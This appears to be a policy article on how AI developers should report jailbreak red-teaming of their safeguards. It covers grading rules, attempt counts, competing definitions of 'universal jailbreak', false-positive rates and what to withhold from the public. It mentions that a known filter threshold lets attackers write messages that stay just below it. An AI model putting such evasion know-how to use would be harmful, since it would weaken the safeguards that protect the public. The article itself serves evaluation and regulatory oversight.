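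FAR.AI explains its grading best. Timm and colleagues used one grader for how fully a reply complied, another for its relevance, and a third for how much of an expected list of harmful details it contained. A reply had to score at least 0.75 out of 1 for compliance and relevance, and at least 0.5 for harmful details. A company can publish a rule like this and its error rates, but it should give the list of expected details to a regulator instead, because publishing the list would reveal some of the harmful information.

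### Harm pathway

The harm pathway is how the attacker would cause the harm. A safe public description might be "help with troubleshooting laboratory work on a known pathogen", which specifies the kind of help but leaves out the pathogen's name and the steps.

A published threat model should state what obstacle the developer assumes attackers face. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the developer tested the part of the process that actually holds attackers back. STREAM's sample answer is the clearest example of stating this obstacle.

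Companies should give the full pathway to a regulator rather than publish it, because the Frontier Model Forum's case for restricting "fully specified" threat models is strongest for the pathway.

### Attempts and adaptation

The developer should report the number of attempts, the hours spent and whether testers could change their approach after a refusal. Chouldechova and colleagues show why the number of attempts matters, using an earlier study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The first method could pick the best of 392 replies per request, while the second had only one, so the comparison couldn't establish which method was better.

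In a separate check, the researchers sent the set of 160 requests that included the dating-app question to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, and collected 50 replies to each. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The study that supplied those requests had reported 88% for its best jailbreak, although it used a different grader.

FAR.AI reports this field well, giving the number of inputs and stating that the inputs didn't adapt to the model. Companies can make the figures public. If a company's testers succeeded very quickly, it could fix the weakness before publishing how long they took.

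### Active safeguards

A test result should state which safeguards were on. OpenAI's card for Astra does this for the model's 91.5% refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks, but OpenAI's earlier announcement did not.

Some settings affect safety even though they aren't usually considered safeguards. Timm and colleagues report how much reasoning each model did before answering, because more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. If a company tests at the highest reasoning setting and customers use a lower one, the published result may overstate how safe the model is for them.

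Developers can publish the list of safeguards. They should give the exact settings, such as the score at which a filter blocks a message, only to the regulator, since an attacker who knew that score could write messages that stay just below it.

### Success criterion

A grading rule applies to one answer, while a success criterion applies to the whole test. Many developers use "no universal jailbreak" as their criterion, but "universal jailbreak" has several definitions.

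| Source | What a universal jailbreak must do |
|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Give the same response as unrestricted access, with almost no extra effort for each question |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Get detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a domain |
| FAR.AI | Succeed on at least 75% of the test requests in a domain |

A method that gets detailed, accurate answers to 60% of the questions about chemical weapons would be a universal jailbreak under Anthropic's definition but not under FAR.AI's. Two companies could therefore test the same method and disagree about whether a universal jailbreak exists without either making a mistake.

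FAR.AI's criterion is the easiest to apply because it gives a number, unlike the "required launch thresholds" in Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. A company should publish its criterion before the test so that it can't adjust the criterion to fit the result.

### False positives, exclusions and new tests

A company should publish its false-positive rate beside its block rate and describe the harmless requests it used. Anthropic's 2025 filters blocked around a fifth of one set of advanced biology questions, but that figure doesn't show how often they would block ordinary biology questions. BioTIER is the clearest example of reporting both rates because it gives them for every model.

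When a developer excludes a type of attack, such as attacks with images, it should say whether it hasn't tested them, thinks they are unlikely or knows they are a problem. If it doesn't say, readers may assume it thinks the attacks are unlikely when it just hasn't tested them. MLCommons explicitly excludes images and attacks that adapt over several turns. A company can publish most exclusions, but before publishing a weakness it knows of, it should tell the regulator and set a deadline for fixing it.

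The last field states when the result expires. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests testing again when a developer opens a fine-tuning API, or when outsiders release new agent software or find new ways around safeguards. The EU Code requires reassessment when a company has reason to believe its safeguards have become much weaker. Without a trigger, a company could quote a result from May long after it has changed its filters. The company can publish both a date and a list of triggers.

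### Rewriting a one-line claim

Real claims can be very short. According to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), Meta claimed a 98% refusal rate on bioweapons for its Muse Spark model in April 2026. That figure alone leaves most of the ten fields blank.

The next claim is invented: "Our safeguards block 99% of biological misuse attempts." A complete version might read:

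> In September 2026 we tested Model X in our chat app, with refusal training and filters on and account bans off. We assumed 100 lone novice attackers a year, each with $30,000 and three months. Twenty professional red-teamers each sent 250 written requests for help producing known pathogens, and could adapt after refusals. We counted an attempt as successful if the replies so far gave at least half the detail of our unprotected model's answer. The safeguards blocked 99% of the 5,000 attempts. Three red-teamers made all 50 successful attempts. The safeguards also blocked 2% of harmless biology questions. We did not test images, tools, our API, cloud platforms, fine-tuning, vetted accounts or expert attackers. We retest whenever the model, filters or tools change.

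The longer version is less reassuring. The safeguards blocked 99% of attempts, but three of the twenty red-teamers (15%) got past them. If those three shared their methods, other people might get through much faster.

The table shows who could check each phrase and what the company would withhold from the public.

| Phrase | Member of the public | Researcher | Regulator | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
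| "in our chat app" and the list of untested routes | Can see whether their product is covered | Can compare the app with the API | Can compare the tested and released versions | Nothing |
| "filters on and account bans off" | Has to trust it | Usually can't tell which safeguard blocked a request | Can inspect the test settings | Filter thresholds |
| "100 lone novices a year, each with $30,000 and three months" | Can see which attackers are covered | Can dispute the assumption | Can read the evidence for it | Sensitive intelligence |
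| "250 written requests for help producing known pathogens" | Can check that 20 × 250 is 5,000 | Can run a similar test | Can read every request | Requests and pathogen names |
| "Three red-teamers made all 50 successful ones" | Has to trust it | Can look for other jailbreaks | Can recount the successes | The three people's methods |
| "half the detail of our unprotected model's answer" | Can see how strict the rule is | Can't compare without the unprotected model | Can regrade the replies | The model's answers |
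| "2% of harmless biology questions" | May notice wrongly blocked questions | Can estimate the rate with new questions | Can check the original questions | Nothing, except questions kept for later tests |
| "We retest whenever the model, filters or tools change" | Can look for a newer date | Can detect some changes by repeating a test | Can compare test dates with the record of changes | Nothing |

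Nobody can fully verify the assumption that 100 novices will try. A regulator can read the evidence for it but can't count people who have not yet tried. Stating the number is still useful because a reader who thinks it should be 1,000 can recalculate the risk.

### One threat model per model, or one per configuration?

GovAI wants developers to report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration. California's law instead requires a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model.

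Using a single threat model for every configuration avoids repetition. A novice who wants to make a weapon has the same aims and budget in an app as through an API, and a company with 12 configurations might otherwise produce 12 nearly identical documents that nobody reads. But safeguards differ between configurations, and sometimes the likely attacker does too. For a vetted laboratory account, the main danger may be a thief or a dishonest employee instead of a novice with a new account.

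NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) distinguishes tests of a model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, and how AI access changes people's performance. One threat model per AI model could support the first kind of test, but the others depend on what people can actually use. The most practical approach is probably to describe the harm and the common attackers once, then report results separately for each configuration, along with any attackers specific to it.

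### Success rate, hours or money?

OpenAI and MLCommons mostly report success rates. Clymer and colleagues measure how many hours safeguards add to an attacker's work, and FAR.AI estimates the dollar cost of finding a jailbreak.

Attack success rates are easy to calculate but depend on the number of attempts and the choice of requests. The hours an attack takes are closer to what makes an attacker give up, but an expert gets more done in an hour than a novice, and published jailbreaks can reduce the time to minutes. The cost of an attack is useful for comparing attackers with different budgets, but it changes when someone releases a free tool.

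A developer doesn't have to choose one unit. If it publishes the number of attempts and successes, the hours worked and the money spent, readers can calculate most of these measures themselves. The choice is harder to avoid when a company or regulator sets a limit, because a service could pass a limit on success rate and fail one on hours. For example, two services might both block 99% of attempts, but a universal jailbreak might take two hours to find on one and 200 on the other.

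### A fixed list or a free-form argument?

STREAM applies the same criteria to every developer, while a safety case lets the developer build its own argument. The AI Security Institute's template falls between the two because it asks every developer the same questions but doesn't restrict how they answer.

A fixed list makes omissions easy to see. When Reed and colleagues used STREAM to compare three model reports, they found that each included useful details that the others lacked. A list can also be short. Chouldechova and colleagues define a threat model for jailbreaking with three components: what counts as success, which harmful requests are of interest, and the conditions of the attack. Most of the ten fields expand on one of these components.

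However, a company could fill in all ten fields and still not explain why its service is safe. For example, it might test novices thoroughly when funded groups are the greater danger. A safety case has to address that problem because its main claim covers the whole risk and every supporting claim needs evidence. But the company chooses how to divide the argument, so it can argue persuasively and at length about filters while covering account theft in one sentence.

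The two approaches work better together. A company could put the ten fields on the first page and use the rest of the document to argue that they are the right ones. A customer could then check the first page in a few minutes, and a regulator could examine the argument.
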